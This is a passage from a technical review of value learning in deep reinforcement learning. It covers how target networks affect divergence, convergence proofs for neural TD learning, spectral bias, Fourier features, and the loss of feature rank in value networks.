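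With a second weight, a target network can prevent divergence. Let the estimate for A still be $w_1$, but let the estimate for B be $2w_1 + w_2$. B ends the episode with no reward, and training updates A ten times as often as B. The value of $k(B,A)$ is still twice that of $k(A,A)$, and ordinary TD learning still diverges, with estimates that swing between positive and negative. Now suppose a target network holds the targets fixed until the estimates fit them. Updates at A can't raise their own target during that time, and the rare updates at B have time to correct the changes that updates at A cause in B's estimate. When the algorithm first copies the weights to the target network, the estimate for B is exactly 0. At the second copy, the estimate for A is 0 too. With the original single weight and the same data, no value of $w$ fits both targets, and $w$ grows by a factor of about 1.29 per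 copy.

Che, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*, prove that a linear model with more parameters than it needs to fit the data converges off-policy when combined with a target network, provided a certain condition holds. The condition holds, for example, when the data consist of complete trajectories from tasks that end. Neither the target network nor the extra parameters alone guarantee convergence.

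How long the targets stay frozen also matters. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, tested this on Baird's counterexample, a standard problem with no rewards in which a linear model can represent the true values but off-policy TD diverges. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, training diverged when the weights were copied every 1, 5 or 10 steps and converged when they were copied every 500 steps or more. Their analysis requires that fitting each frozen target completely would bring the weights closer to the fixed point. Under this condition, a suitable learning rate and a long enough interval give convergence to a neighbourhood of the fixed point, even for a nonlinear approximator. Without it, lengthening the interval is not enough, though Fellows and colleagues show that a suitable regularisation term can restore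 the condition without moving the fixed point. The benefit of freezing the targets disappears if the learning rate shrinks to zero while the interval stays the same, because the weights then hardly move between copies.

Target networks steady training but do not change the values it converges to (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). In the earlier example where off-policy TD settled on −4.21, adding a target network leads to the same value. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) obtain convergence for several linear off-policy methods, including a form of Q-learning, by also penalising large weights, but this penalty does change the values that training converges to. Delayed targets also make an agent need more experience, as Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*.

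### How often value estimates blow up in practice

Achiam and colleagues looked for conditions under which every update brings the Q-values closer to the optimal ones, measured by the largest error. For a fixed kernel and a small enough learning rate, it is sufficient that every state-action pair $i$ satisfies

$$(1+\gamma)\sum_{j \ne i} |K_{ij}|\,\rho_j \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,K_{ii}\,\rho_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of updates at that pair. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the influence of all other pairs together must stay below about 0.5 per cent of the pair's influence on itself. The wide ReLU network above, with a kernel of 0.16 between unrelated inputs, comes nowhere near this. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive. Failing it does not imply divergence, so it can't tell us how often deep Q-learning actually diverges.

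Van Hasselt and colleagues measured that directly by training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They ran each of 336 combinations of settings three times on each game, for about 57,000 runs in total. Each run lasted roughly 20 million frames, which is too short for the best scores but long enough to see how the estimates develop. The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted a run as *soft divergence* if any estimate went beyond that limit.

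No run diverged without bound. But 61 per cent of the runs with plain Q-learning, which takes its targets from the network in training, went past 100. Many of them reached more than a million and then came back down. Van Hasselt and colleagues saw the same rise and recovery in the single-weight example after they added a second trainable parameter. The rate of soft divergence depended strongly on all three parts of the triad:

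| Change to plain Q-learning | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 observed rewards before bootstrapping | 94% → 21% |
| From uniform replay to strongly prioritised replay | 52% → 77% |
| From small to larger networks | 53% → 67% |

Prioritised replay picks transitions with large TD errors more often, which moves the data further from what the current policy would produce. Network size had the opposite effect to the one van Hasselt and colleagues had expected, as they had reasoned that a more flexible network would behave more like a table. Measurements by Achiam and colleagues suggest why it might not. They computed the kernels of untrained, fully connected networks on 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robots. Influence between pairs, relative to each pair's influence on itself, rose with depth but showed no clear relation to width. Van Hasselt and colleagues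 used convolutional networks, so this is only a partial explanation.

The rate also depended on which network supplied the bootstrapped value. A variant that chose the next action with a target network, but took its value from the network in training, had a rate of 33 per cent. Using separate networks for the two steps reduces the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates, but in this variant the bootstrapped value can still move with each update. Double Q-learning, which chooses the action with the current network and takes its value from the target network, had a rate of about 10 per cent.

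Runs with unrealistic values usually played badly, but some agents with estimates near 1,000 still scored reasonably well, probably because the errors did not change the ranking of actions. The best single configuration combined plain Q-learning (no target network) with ten-step targets, a large network and uniform replay. The larger networks also scored best, despite more frequent soft divergence. Stable value estimates are therefore a helpful sign, but they do not reliably show how well an agent plays.

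Achiam and colleagues built an algorithm, PreQN, that cancels the influence between states, to test whether that influence caused instability. For each batch, PreQN computes the kernel matrix $K$, solves $KZ = \delta$, and uses $Z$ in place of the TD errors $\delta$. Each estimate in the batch then changes in proportion to its own error, as it would in a table. On five simulated-robot tasks, PreQN without target networks was competitive with two standard actor-critic methods, TD3 and SAC. It did better on some tasks, such as Ant, and worse on others, such as Hopper.

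This supports the kernel explanation, with two reservations. First, PreQN worked best with sine units and sometimes diverged with ReLU units, and it cancels influence only within a batch, so the values of states outside the batch still change. Second, switching TD3 from ReLU to sine units made its updates match their targets more closely, as expected from the kernel measurements, but generally lowered its performance. Achiam and colleagues had not retuned TD3 for sine units, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it gives no reason to think that less influence between states always makes a better agent.

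### What convergence proofs cover

The proofs for neural networks avoid divergence by restricting the network, the data or the training procedure.

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference Learning Converges to Global Optima*, keep the network close to its initial linear approximation. They train only the hidden-layer weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, using independent samples from the policy under evaluation. After each update, the algorithm moves the weights back if they are beyond a fixed distance from their starting point, and it returns the weights' average over all updates. The squared distance to the TD fixed point of the linear approximation then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates, or $1/T$ if each update uses exact averages instead of samples.

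The network's finite width $m$ leaves an additional error. The slowest-shrinking term in this error scales as $m^{-1/4}$, so halving that term takes sixteen times the width. The fixed point can be wrong by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest achievable error, the same factor as in Agazzi and Lu's bound for plain TD. Using on-policy samples removes one part of the deadly triad, off-policy training. DQN, by contrast, trains all the layers of a deeper network on data from many old policies, and doesn't hold the weights near their starting point.

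Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, let the features change. They work in the mean-field regime, where a network with one hidden layer has infinitely many units and training moves the distribution of their weights. They add random noise to the updates and a penalty on large weights. If the target were frozen, these two additions would pull the distribution towards a single optimum at a rate of at least $\rho\tau$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the noise and $\rho$ depends on the shape of the problem. The real target moves along with the network, and a constant $L_p$ limits how strongly this movement can disturb training. If

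$$\rho\tau > L_p,$$

training converges exponentially fast to a unique solution. The condition compares the same two speeds as the example with A and B, namely how fast the estimate approaches its target and how fast the target moves away.

The price is bias, because the solution includes the effects of the noise and the penalty. If the network can represent the true value function and the data are on-policy, the mean squared error is at most

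$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights that represent the true values are from the bell-shaped distribution that the regularisation favours. A strong enough penalty on the weights guarantees stability, but a very strong one also makes this bound looser. Settai and colleagues prove convergence for off-policy Q-learning too, in a version that replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth average.

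Their theorems describe continuous training with exact averages and don't cover finite width, finite steps or sampling noise. Settai and colleagues also trained finite networks to evaluate fixed policies in two simplified Atari games. In Asterix, the TD error without regularisation fell at first and then rose, and regularisation largely prevented the rise. In Breakout, training was already stable and regularisation helped less. In both games, the noise had little effect beyond that of the penalty. They did not estimate $\rho$ or $L_p$, so the experiment doesn't show whether the networks met the condition.

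St-Arnaud and colleagues come closer to the training schedule of DQN, with mini-batches that change and targets that stay frozen for a while. They take the infinitely wide limit, where the kernel is fixed, and assume that each action has a certain outcome. If training switches to a batch $X$ at time $t_b$ with frozen targets $y$, the estimates until the next switch are

$$Q_t(x) = Q_{t_b}(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-(t-t_b)K(X,X)}\right)\left(y - Q_{t_b}(X)\right).$$

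The last bracket is the error on the batch when training switches to it. The exponential gives the part of that error remaining at time $t$, and the kernel spreads the correction to all other inputs. Training on each new batch starts from the function learned from the previous one, so the order of the batches affects the result even though the kernel never changes.

Between two changes of target, training is ordinary regression, and the error on the batch shrinks towards zero. The values may still fail to converge over many changes of target, as in the single-weight example. In a test on a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to near zero. Such a low loss shows that the estimates match their current targets, but those targets may be wrong. The formula also relies on a fixed kernel, while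 training changes the kernel of any finite network.

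## Which parts of the value function are learned first

The order in which a network corrects its errors matters because off-policy agents don't train long enough to remove them all. Given enough training on frozen targets, a wide network would remove every error on its training states, but these agents take a limited number of gradient steps between batches of new experience. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) compares this to stopping the training of an ordinary network early. The estimates the agent acts on may therefore lack parts of the value function that training corrects slowly, even if the network could represent them.

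### Spectral bias

With a fixed kernel and frozen targets, training removes some patterns of error faster than others. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix $K$. If the errors across the training states form an eigenvector, each update shrinks them all by the same factor. Their size decays as $e^{-\kappa t}$, where $\kappa$ is the eigenvalue and $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate.

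When the inputs lie evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the distance between them, these patterns are waves, and each frequency is learned at its own rate. For a ReLU network, the eigenvalue falls roughly with the square of the frequency, according to *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (Li and Pathak, 2021). A wave with ten cycles around the circle therefore needs about 100 times as much training as a wave with one. This tendency to fit slowly varying parts first is called *spectral bias*. With smooth activation functions, the gap in training time grows exponentially with frequency, according to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026). The review *Spectral methods* (2026) describes supervised learning experiments in which networks also matched the low frequencies of their target before the high ones.

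Suppose $\kappa$ is 1 for the slow wave and 0.01 for the fast one. At $t = 3$ the network has fitted 95 per cent of the slow wave and 3 per cent of the fast one. If the fast wave is noise in the targets, this is a good time to stop training. If it belongs to the true values, the agent acts on estimates that lack most of it.

### The opposite order in tabular TD learning

In a table, TD learning corrects rapid variation first. Lyle and colleagues show this for very small steps that update all states equally often. The estimates then follow

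$$\frac{dV}{dt} = r + \gamma P V - V, \qquad V_t - V^\pi = e^{-t(I - \gamma P)}\,(V_0 - V^\pi).$$

The patterns that matter here are the eigenvectors of the transition matrix $P$. If $P$ has a full set of eigenvectors with real eigenvalues, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as

$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}.$$

If two states, A and B, always lead to each other, the transition matrix has one eigenvector with the same value at both states ($\lambda = 1$) and one with opposite values ($\lambda = -1$). Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$. When both estimates are too high by 1, both targets are too high by 0.99, so the TD error at each state is −0.01. When the estimate for A is too high by 1 and the estimate for B is too low by 1, the target for A is too low by 0.99, so its TD error is −1.99. The alternating error therefore shrinks 199 times as fast as the shared one. With a learning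 rate of 0.1, TD learning takes about 3 rounds of updates to halve the alternating error and about 690 to halve the shared one. Monte Carlo learning takes about 7 rounds to halve either error.

Lyle and colleagues call a function smooth if its value at each state is close to its expected value at the next state. For an eigenvector this gap is proportional to $1-\lambda$, so a higher eigenvalue means a smoother function. They also work out how much each eigenvector contributes to the TD error. If the eigenvectors are at right angles to each other, as they are when $P$ is symmetric, and $e_i$ is the remaining error along eigenvector $i$, then

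$$\|r + \gamma P V - V\|^2 = \sum_i (1-\gamma\lambda_i)^2\, e_i^2.$$

The non-smooth errors dominate this sum. In the two-state example, a shared error has to be 199 times as large as an alternating one to produce the same TD error. So a low TD error is good evidence that the estimates have the right differences between successive states, but poor evidence that their overall level is right.

Lyle and colleagues illustrated the analysis on MountainCar. They divided its states into a grid, computed the eigenvectors for a near-optimal policy, and ran tabular TD learning with a learning rate of 0.1. They compared the 25 smoothest eigenvectors with 25 that had negative eigenvalues. The error shrank faster, relative to its starting size, for those with negative eigenvalues. The value function consists mostly of smooth eigenvectors, and the others are needed only to reproduce its sharp jump, so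 TD learned a minor part of the function first. The run used a table, so it confirms the formula but doesn't show what a network does.

Episode termination and target networks, both common in reinforcement learning, change these rates. If each step ends the episode with a probability of 1 per cent, the eigenvalue of the constant pattern drops from 1 to 0.99, and its error shrinks about twice as fast, though still slowly. A target network has a larger effect. If the agent fits each frozen target completely, one round multiplies the error along an eigenvector by $\gamma\lambda$. The constant and alternating errors then both shrink by 1 per cent per round, while errors with $\lambda$ near 0 disappear fastest.

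### Combining the two tendencies

When a network learns by TD, the kernel and the transition matrix both affect the speed. If $K$ happens to have the same eigenvectors as $P$, the rate for each one is the product

$$\kappa\,(1-\gamma\lambda).$$

In the two-state example, the network learns the shared part first only if the kernel's eigenvalue for that part is more than 199 times its eigenvalue for the alternating part. If the kernel is 1 between each state and itself and $c$ between A and B, these eigenvalues are $1+c$ and $1-c$, so the condition becomes $c > 0.99$. In general, $c$ must exceed $\gamma$. For the infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, $c > 0.99$ requires the inputs for A and B to lie within about 3 degrees of each other.

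With more states, the two tendencies can nearly cancel. Suppose 50 states form a circle, the policy steps left or right at random, and the kernel's eigenvalues fall exactly with the square of the frequency. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the rates are:

| Cycles around the circle | Regression with this kernel | TD in a table | TD with this kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.0080 |
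| 25 | 0.0016 | 1.99 | 0.0032 |

In regression, the network fits the highest-frequency wave 625 times more slowly than the lowest-frequency one. In TD learning, the difference is less than sixfold. With a kernel that favours low frequencies more strongly, such as that of a network with smooth activation functions, the network would still learn the low-frequency waves clearly first. With a very local kernel, it would learn the high-frequency waves first. In most environments $K$ and $P$ don't share eigenvectors, and Lyle and colleagues note that the combined rates then have no simple formula.

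Lyle and colleagues also conclude that a smooth kernel can extend smooth patterns to new states, but that TD targets contain those patterns only late in training. They tested this on random graphs, using a random-walk policy and a kernel made from the 20 smoothest eigenvectors. They fitted the values at a random subset of states and measured the error over the whole graph. Training on more states reduced the error when the target was the true value function or its smooth part, but not when the target contained only the 20 least smooth eigenvectors. Targets that included only a few observed rewards also generalised worse than targets that included many. In a network, fitting such early targets may also have lasting effects on the features.

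### Two meanings of "smooth"

Lyle and colleagues measure smoothness across successive states, whereas Yang and colleagues measure it across similar inputs, as does other work on spectral bias. The two definitions agree in the circle example because neighbouring states there are also neighbouring inputs. Lyle and colleagues expect them to agree in most settings of interest, but give a door between two levels of a video game as an exception. The last frame before the door and the first frame after it look quite different, but they are one step apart and have similar values.

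In MountainCar, by contrast, almost identical inputs can have noticeably different values. At the same position, a slightly higher speed may be just enough to carry the car over the hill, while a slightly lower one forces it to roll back and try again.

True value functions tend to be smooth over time. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, values can be as high as 100, yet the value of a state never differs from the expected value of the next state by more than 1. No similar limit applies to the difference in value between two nearby inputs that lead to different futures. Parts of a value function can therefore vary little over time but a great deal across inputs, and both properties make them slow to learn.

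### Evidence that value networks underfit

Yang and colleagues tested this on environments adapted from those of Dong and colleagues. The state is a number between 0 and 1, the reward equals the state, and each of the two actions moves the agent according to a random piecewise linear function with ten kinks. The training data covered both actions at 1,000 evenly spaced states. A four-layer network with 400 units per layer, trained for 400 passes through the data, smoothed over much of the optimal Q-function.

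The original four-layer network also underfitted when Yang and colleagues trained it directly on the correct values, so bootstrapping wasn't the cause. Using a twelve-layer network didn't solve the problem. The four-layer network fitted the values well after 2,000 passes, so it had enough capacity but needed more training. This weakens Dong and colleagues' capacity explanation for DQN's failure, although their hardest environment was different and they trained for up to a million episodes.

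Yang and colleagues also found that raising the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.99, which lengthens the horizon, shifted more of the optimal value function's variation to high frequencies. Each application of the Bellman equation passes the values through the dynamics again and adds more folds. Agents that plan further ahead therefore need more of the high-frequency detail that networks learn last.

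*Fourier Features in Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks* (Brellmann, Filliat and Frehse, 2023) reports a similar experiment with two kinks instead of ten. None of the ordinary networks captured the high frequencies, including the widest, which had four layers of 4,096 units.

### Fourier features

A network can learn rapid variation sooner if its first layer already supplies it. Yang and colleagues replaced that layer with *learned Fourier features*,

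$$\sin(Wx + b),$$

and kept ReLU units in the later layers. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ along with the other weights. Larger entries in $W$ make the sine waves oscillate faster across the inputs, and a setting called the bandwidth determines how large these entries are at the start.

The bandwidth also controls how far an update spreads. For a wide network with one layer of sine and cosine features and inputs of length 1, Li and Pathak derive the kernel

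$$k(x,x') = \left(2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x-x'\|^2\right)e^{-\sigma^2\|x-x'\|^2/2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the initial weights. At a distance of 0.2, an update has 97 per cent of its full effect if $\sigma = 1$ and 13 per cent if $\sigma = 10$. Fast oscillation and weak influence between states therefore come together.

On the ten-kink environment, Yang and colleagues' network with Fourier features fitted the values in 400 passes. They then added the features to soft actor-critic (SAC) on eight simulated-robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The modified agent learned faster than ordinary SAC on the more complex tasks and equally well on the simpler ones. It matched ordinary SAC with a quarter of the gradient updates on a Walker task and a sixth on Quadruped-run, where training took 32 per cent less time. Giving ordinary SAC more updates improved its results on Walker-run but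 made training collapse on Quadruped-run, so extra updates are not a reliable substitute for the features. Nearly all the benefit came from using the features in the critic, and using them only in the actor made little difference.

Yang and colleagues also removed the target network. The ordinary agent then failed on all eight tasks, while the agent with Fourier features kept its full performance on two, learned less well on three and failed on the other three. In the ten-kink environment, the value estimates learned with a target network had the right shape but were off by a large constant. This offset disappeared without the target network, which they call a curious finding. One explanation, from the eigenvector analysis, is that a constant error shrinks by only a factor of $\gamma$ each time the agent fits a frozen target.

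Brellmann and colleagues used fixed cosine waves as inputs instead of learned ones. The full set contains every combination of frequencies across the state variables, which makes 46,656 features for six variables with frequencies from 0 to 5. A lighter version treats each variable separately and needs only 36. With DQN, both versions sped up learning on three of four small control tasks and did no harm on the fourth, over 30 runs each. The lighter version also improved PPO, an on-policy actor-critic method, on all five robot tasks tested.

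Their measurements support the link with interference. On MountainCar, the average cosine similarity between the loss gradients of different transitions fell from 0.24 to 0.10 with the full set of features. In three of the four tasks, the trained networks were also less sensitive to small changes in their input, so access to high frequencies doesn't necessarily make a network's value function more jagged.

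### The cost of fitting fine detail

A network that learns high frequencies faster also fits noise at those frequencies faster. In the earlier example with two waves, if the first layer gave both waves a rate of 1, the network would fit 95 per cent of each by $t = 3$, whether the fast wave was signal or noise. Reinforcement learning targets contain a lot of noise from random transitions, small samples and errors in the bootstrapped values.

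Too much detail hurt performance in several experiments. Brellmann and colleagues found that, on all tasks but one, DQN's reward rose and then fell as they added higher frequencies. The best bandwidth in Yang and colleagues' experiments differed by a factor of 30 between tasks. In *Beyond ReLU*, Yazdannik, Tayefi and Sanisales (2025) report a similar trade-off when the inputs to DQN are Chebyshev polynomials, which oscillate more as their degree increases. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, degree 4 scored 347.9, an ordinary network 250.5 and degree 8 144.0. On MountainCar, all degrees beat the ordinary network. On Acrobot, the best degree scored −85.5 and the ordinary network −86.0, which is no real difference. Yazdannik and colleagues liken the drop at degree 8 on CartPole to overfitting, but each result averages only three runs.

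*Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Garbers, 2026) measures a critic's complexity by how evenly the singular values of its weight matrices are spread, which is not the same as frequency. Less complex critics were associated with higher returns for TD3 on two tasks, but directly penalising complexity brought no clear gain on any of four tasks. Each setting had two runs, and the differences in return were within the variation between runs.

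Li and Pathak, who developed learned Fourier features independently of Yang and colleagues, give the opposite explanation for why these features help. They think ordinary networks fit too much high-frequency noise because the eigenvalues decline quadratically, which is fairly slow. They therefore initialised their features at low frequencies to filter out the noise. Their agents did clearly better than ordinary ones on six of eight control tasks and slightly better on the other two. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 30 to the targets, the agents with Fourier features kept more of their performance. They acknowledge that such a filter can't help when noise and signal have the same frequencies.

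*Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs by tracking the weights of the sine layer. Both designs ended at similar frequencies, far above most of their starting points, because the weights grew during training. Only agents that started at very high frequencies differed, and they learned poorly. This contradicts the idea that Li and Pathak's features work by staying at low frequencies, but does not explain their results with noisy targets.

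The high frequencies made agents more sensitive to noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added noise to the observations of agents trained without it. On Quadruped-run with moderate noise, the agent with Fourier features scored about 250 and the ReLU agent about 400, although the Fourier agent did better when the noise was low. Averaged over eight tasks, the same noise changed the first-layer outputs about five times as much with Fourier features as with ReLU units. Because the noise was in the inputs, this experiment shows that the learned function changes sharply between similar states. It does not show that the critic had fitted noise in its targets.

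Weight decay, which penalises large weights, limits the growth in frequency. With it, the Fourier agents performed about as well as ordinary ReLU agents under noisy observations on six of the eight tasks. Early in training, they did better on Quadruped-run and Humanoid-run. But weight decay also helped the ReLU agents, which then did at least as well under noise as the Fourier agents on every task.

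## How training on changing targets alters the network's features

Training a finite network changes its kernel as well as its values. The targets that an agent fits early can therefore affect how later updates spread, long after it has replaced them. Researchers have reported two seemingly opposite changes. Some find that trained value networks behave too much like tables, and others find that they merge states they should keep apart.

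Much of the evidence concerns the last hidden layer. Its outputs $\phi(s)$ for a state $s$ are the state's *features*, and the value estimate is a weighted sum of them, $V(s) = u^\top \phi(s)$. The weights $u$ contribute $\phi(x)^\top\phi(y)$ to the kernel $k(x,y)$, and the network's other weights contribute the rest.

### Why uneven targets weaken generalisation

Suppose states A and B have similar features and the same value estimate, but the TD error is $\delta$ at A and $-\delta$ at B. If training could move each state's features freely, one gradient step would add $\eta\delta u$ to $\phi(A)$ and subtract it from $\phi(B)$. The inner product of their features would become

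$$\phi(A)^\top\phi(B) - \eta^2\delta^2\|u\|^2.$$

Later updates at A would then have less effect on B. If both states had a TD error of $\delta$ and estimates of zero, the inner product would rise by the same amount. Real networks compute all states' features with shared weights, so this shows only a tendency.

Lyle and colleagues make a more general argument. Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, so the weights drift away from the path that infinitely small steps would follow. To second order, the correction depends on

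$$\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_w\|\nabla_w L\|^2 + \gamma\,(\nabla_w V^\top P\,\nabla_w V)\,f,$$

where $L$ is the squared TD error with frozen targets and $f$ is the semi-gradient update. The part with $L$ also occurs in supervised learning and favours flat regions, where small weight changes hardly affect the loss. The part with $P$ occurs only in TD learning and depends on how the gradients at successive states line up.

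Early TD targets vary sharply from state to state because TD learning picks up non-smooth patterns first. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network can fit such targets in a flat region only if an update at one state hardly affects the others. They acknowledge that the term with $P$ seems to encourage alignment between successive states, which would have the opposite effect. They answer that the unevenness of the early targets matters more, but this argument is informal, and the formula doesn't show which effect is stronger.

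They also tested the idea directly by training networks on rapidly varying functions and then on a value function. They measured the error on the training states and on a finer set of states in between. The pre-trained networks interpolated badly between training states, so the early targets had a lasting effect.

### Update rank

To measure how far updates spread in a trained agent, Lyle and colleagues sample transitions from its replay buffer. For each transition $i$ they take one optimiser step from the current weights $w$, which gives weights $w_i$, and record the change in the estimate for every sampled state $x_j$:

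$$A_{ij} = V_{w_i}(x_j) - V_w(x_j).$$

The *update rank* is the number of singular values of $A$ that exceed a tenth of the largest one. (A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches vectors along perpendicular directions.) In a table, each update changes one entry, so $A$ is diagonal and usually has a high rank. With a single weight, all rows of $A$ are proportional and the rank is 1. The update rank reflects momentum and adaptive step sizes, which the kernel leaves out, but it also depends on the TD errors. For example, a table with TD errors of 1, 1 and 0.05 at three states has an update rank of 2, even though each update changes only one entry.

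On Atari, DQN agents started with a low update rank. After 5 million frames, the rank had risen well above that level in games with frequent rewards, and the update matrices resembled those of a lookup table. Agents that received no reward kept a low update rank, as expected from the theory, because their targets contain no sharp variation. Results were similar for C51, an algorithm that predicts the distribution of returns instead of their average.

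Lyle and colleagues then compared actors and critics on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. They trained two algorithms, PPO and DAAC, on ten levels per game. PPO's actor and critic share most of their layers, while DAAC's are separate networks. DAAC's critic had the highest update rank in every game at least early in training, and often throughout. The actors started with the lowest, though some overtook the critic later.

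This comparison is imperfect because a critic's entries in $A$ are changes in value, which can be negative, while an actor's are the sizes of changes in action probabilities, which cannot. Matrices without negative entries tend to have one dominant singular value, which lowers the measured rank. Comparing actors that share layers with a critic to actors that do not avoids this problem. In several games, including *bigfish*, *heist* and *miner*, the actors that shared no layers had a clearly lower update rank early in training. This is better evidence that TD training itself weakens generalisation between states.

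### The comparison with supervised learning

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, had already compared TD learning with supervised learning on the same images. They turned image classification into a reinforcement learning task in which the agent first sees only an 8-by-8-pixel window. The agent can move the window to reveal more of the image or guess one of ten classes, and the episode ends when it guesses correctly or after 20 steps. They trained Q-learning agents on this task and ordinary classifiers on the full images, varying the sizes of the network and training set.

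Among the classifiers, weaker interference went with a smaller gap between training and test performance (correlation above 0.9), but among Q-learning agents with enough training data, it went with a larger gap. Bengio and colleagues conclude that TD networks with weak interference often memorise. However, value learning is a form of regression, and two ordinary regression problems also showed a negative correlation between interference and the gap when all training-set sizes were pooled, so part of the contrast may come from the difference between regression and classification.

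Their Atari experiments isolate the effect of bootstrapping better, because every network in them is trained by regression. After an update at one state, they measured how much the TD loss fell at states up to 30 steps before or after it. When the targets were observed returns or a trained agent's value estimates, the loss fell most at states within about ten steps. When the network learned from its own changing estimates, the reduction was less than a tenth as large and faded over fewer steps. In tests with TD($\lambda$), the gradients at neighbouring states became more similar as $\lambda$ approached 1 and the targets relied less on bootstrapping.

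Bengio and colleagues suspect that inconsistent TD errors are responsible. Suppose there are no rewards, $\gamma = 1$, and the estimates along a path are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Every TD error is +1, so an update that raises all the estimates helps everywhere. If the estimates are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors alternate between +1 and −1, and an update that moves all the estimates in the same direction improves half of them and worsens the rest. On *MsPacman*, DQN agents with both strong interference and frequent sign changes in their TD errors scored much worse than other agents. Weak interference may therefore protect an agent from its own inconsistent targets.

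### Feature rank collapse

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report what looks like the reverse problem. They collected the features of a batch of state-action pairs in a matrix $\Phi$, with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$. The *effective rank* is the smallest $k$ for which

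$$\frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_k}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d} \ge 0.99.$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 1,000, 5, 3 and 1 give an effective rank of 1, because the largest alone makes up 99.1 per cent of the sum. A low effective rank means the last layer has few independent directions for building its value estimates.

When DQN learned from a fixed set of Atari data, the effective rank rose or held steady for a while and then fell, often to between 20 and 100 for 512 features. Four times as much data didn't prevent the fall. Agents that collected their own data lost rank faster, and performed worse, when they took more gradient steps per step of experience. In a small grid world where the optimal Q-function is known, the best linear fit to it from the learned features became less accurate as the rank fell.

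Kumar and colleagues found a collapse when they evaluated a fixed policy with bootstrapped targets, but not when they trained on observed returns. On the grid world, the collapse persisted even when they started each round of fitting with a new, untrained network. The targets were then the only link between rounds, so the damage must have carried over through them.

A simplified model shows how this could happen. Each round of fitting stops early and slightly smooths its targets, and the smoothed estimates go into the next round's targets. Suppose each round of fitting and bootstrapping multiplies one pattern in the values by 0.99 and another by 0.5, and the rewards then add 1 to both. Both patterns have size 1 after the first round, but over many rounds the first approaches 100 and the second approaches 2. Part of this imbalance is correct, because the true values also give more weight to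 patterns that persist from state to state.

To counteract the collapse, Kumar and colleagues added a penalty of $\sigma_{\max}^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2$ to the loss, which favours singular values of similar size. With a fixed dataset, this improved DQN on all 16 Atari games tested, by a median of 74.5 per cent. It improved CQL, a method that lowers the estimates for actions outside the data, on 11 of the 16. When agents collected their own data, the penalty raised the median score of Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, by 20.6 per cent but lowered that of plain DQN by 11.5 per cent. Kumar and colleagues say the penalty treats a symptom rather than the cause.

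### Alignment between successive features

Their next study looked for that cause. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, tracked the inner product $\phi(s,a)^\top\phi(s',a')$ between the features of a state-action pair and those of the pair that supplies its target. They trained four kinds of value network on 1 per cent of a DQN agent's data from two Atari games:

- regression on observed returns;
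- offline SARSA, which bootstraps from the next action in the data;
- TD learning with a next action sampled from the policy that gathered the data;
- Q-learning, which bootstraps from the action with the highest estimate.

The inner product stayed low and fairly flat for regression and SARSA, but kept growing for TD learning and Q-learning, even while the average Q-value was stable. SARSA also bootstraps, so bootstrapping alone is not enough to cause this alignment, which Kumar and colleagues call *feature co-adaptation*. It appeared when the target used a state-action pair that need not occur in the data, even if the behaviour policy could well have chosen that action.

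Their explanation starts from the many weight settings that fit all the TD targets of a large network. Noise in the updates keeps moving the weights among these settings, and they come to rest only where a further quantity is stationary. In its simplest form, that quantity is

$$R(w) = \sum_i \Big(\|\nabla_w Q(s_i,a_i)\|^2 - \gamma\,\nabla_w Q(s_i,a_i)^\top\nabla_w Q(s'_i,a'_i)\Big),$$

where training treats the gradient at the next pair as a constant. Supervised learning has only the squared-length term, which favours small gradients. The term with $\gamma$ rewards alignment between the two sides of the Bellman equation. If every next pair is also a training pair, the squared-length term limits this alignment. If the next pair is absent from the data, its gradient can grow without any such penalty.

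The result assumes that the network has more parameters than there are data points, that the TD error is zero on every transition, and that the noise takes a particular form. It also assumes a technical condition on how the gradients line up with the directions in which training corrects errors.

Strong alignment can make training unstable. For TD learning with fixed features, Kumar and colleagues prove that the weights don't converge if

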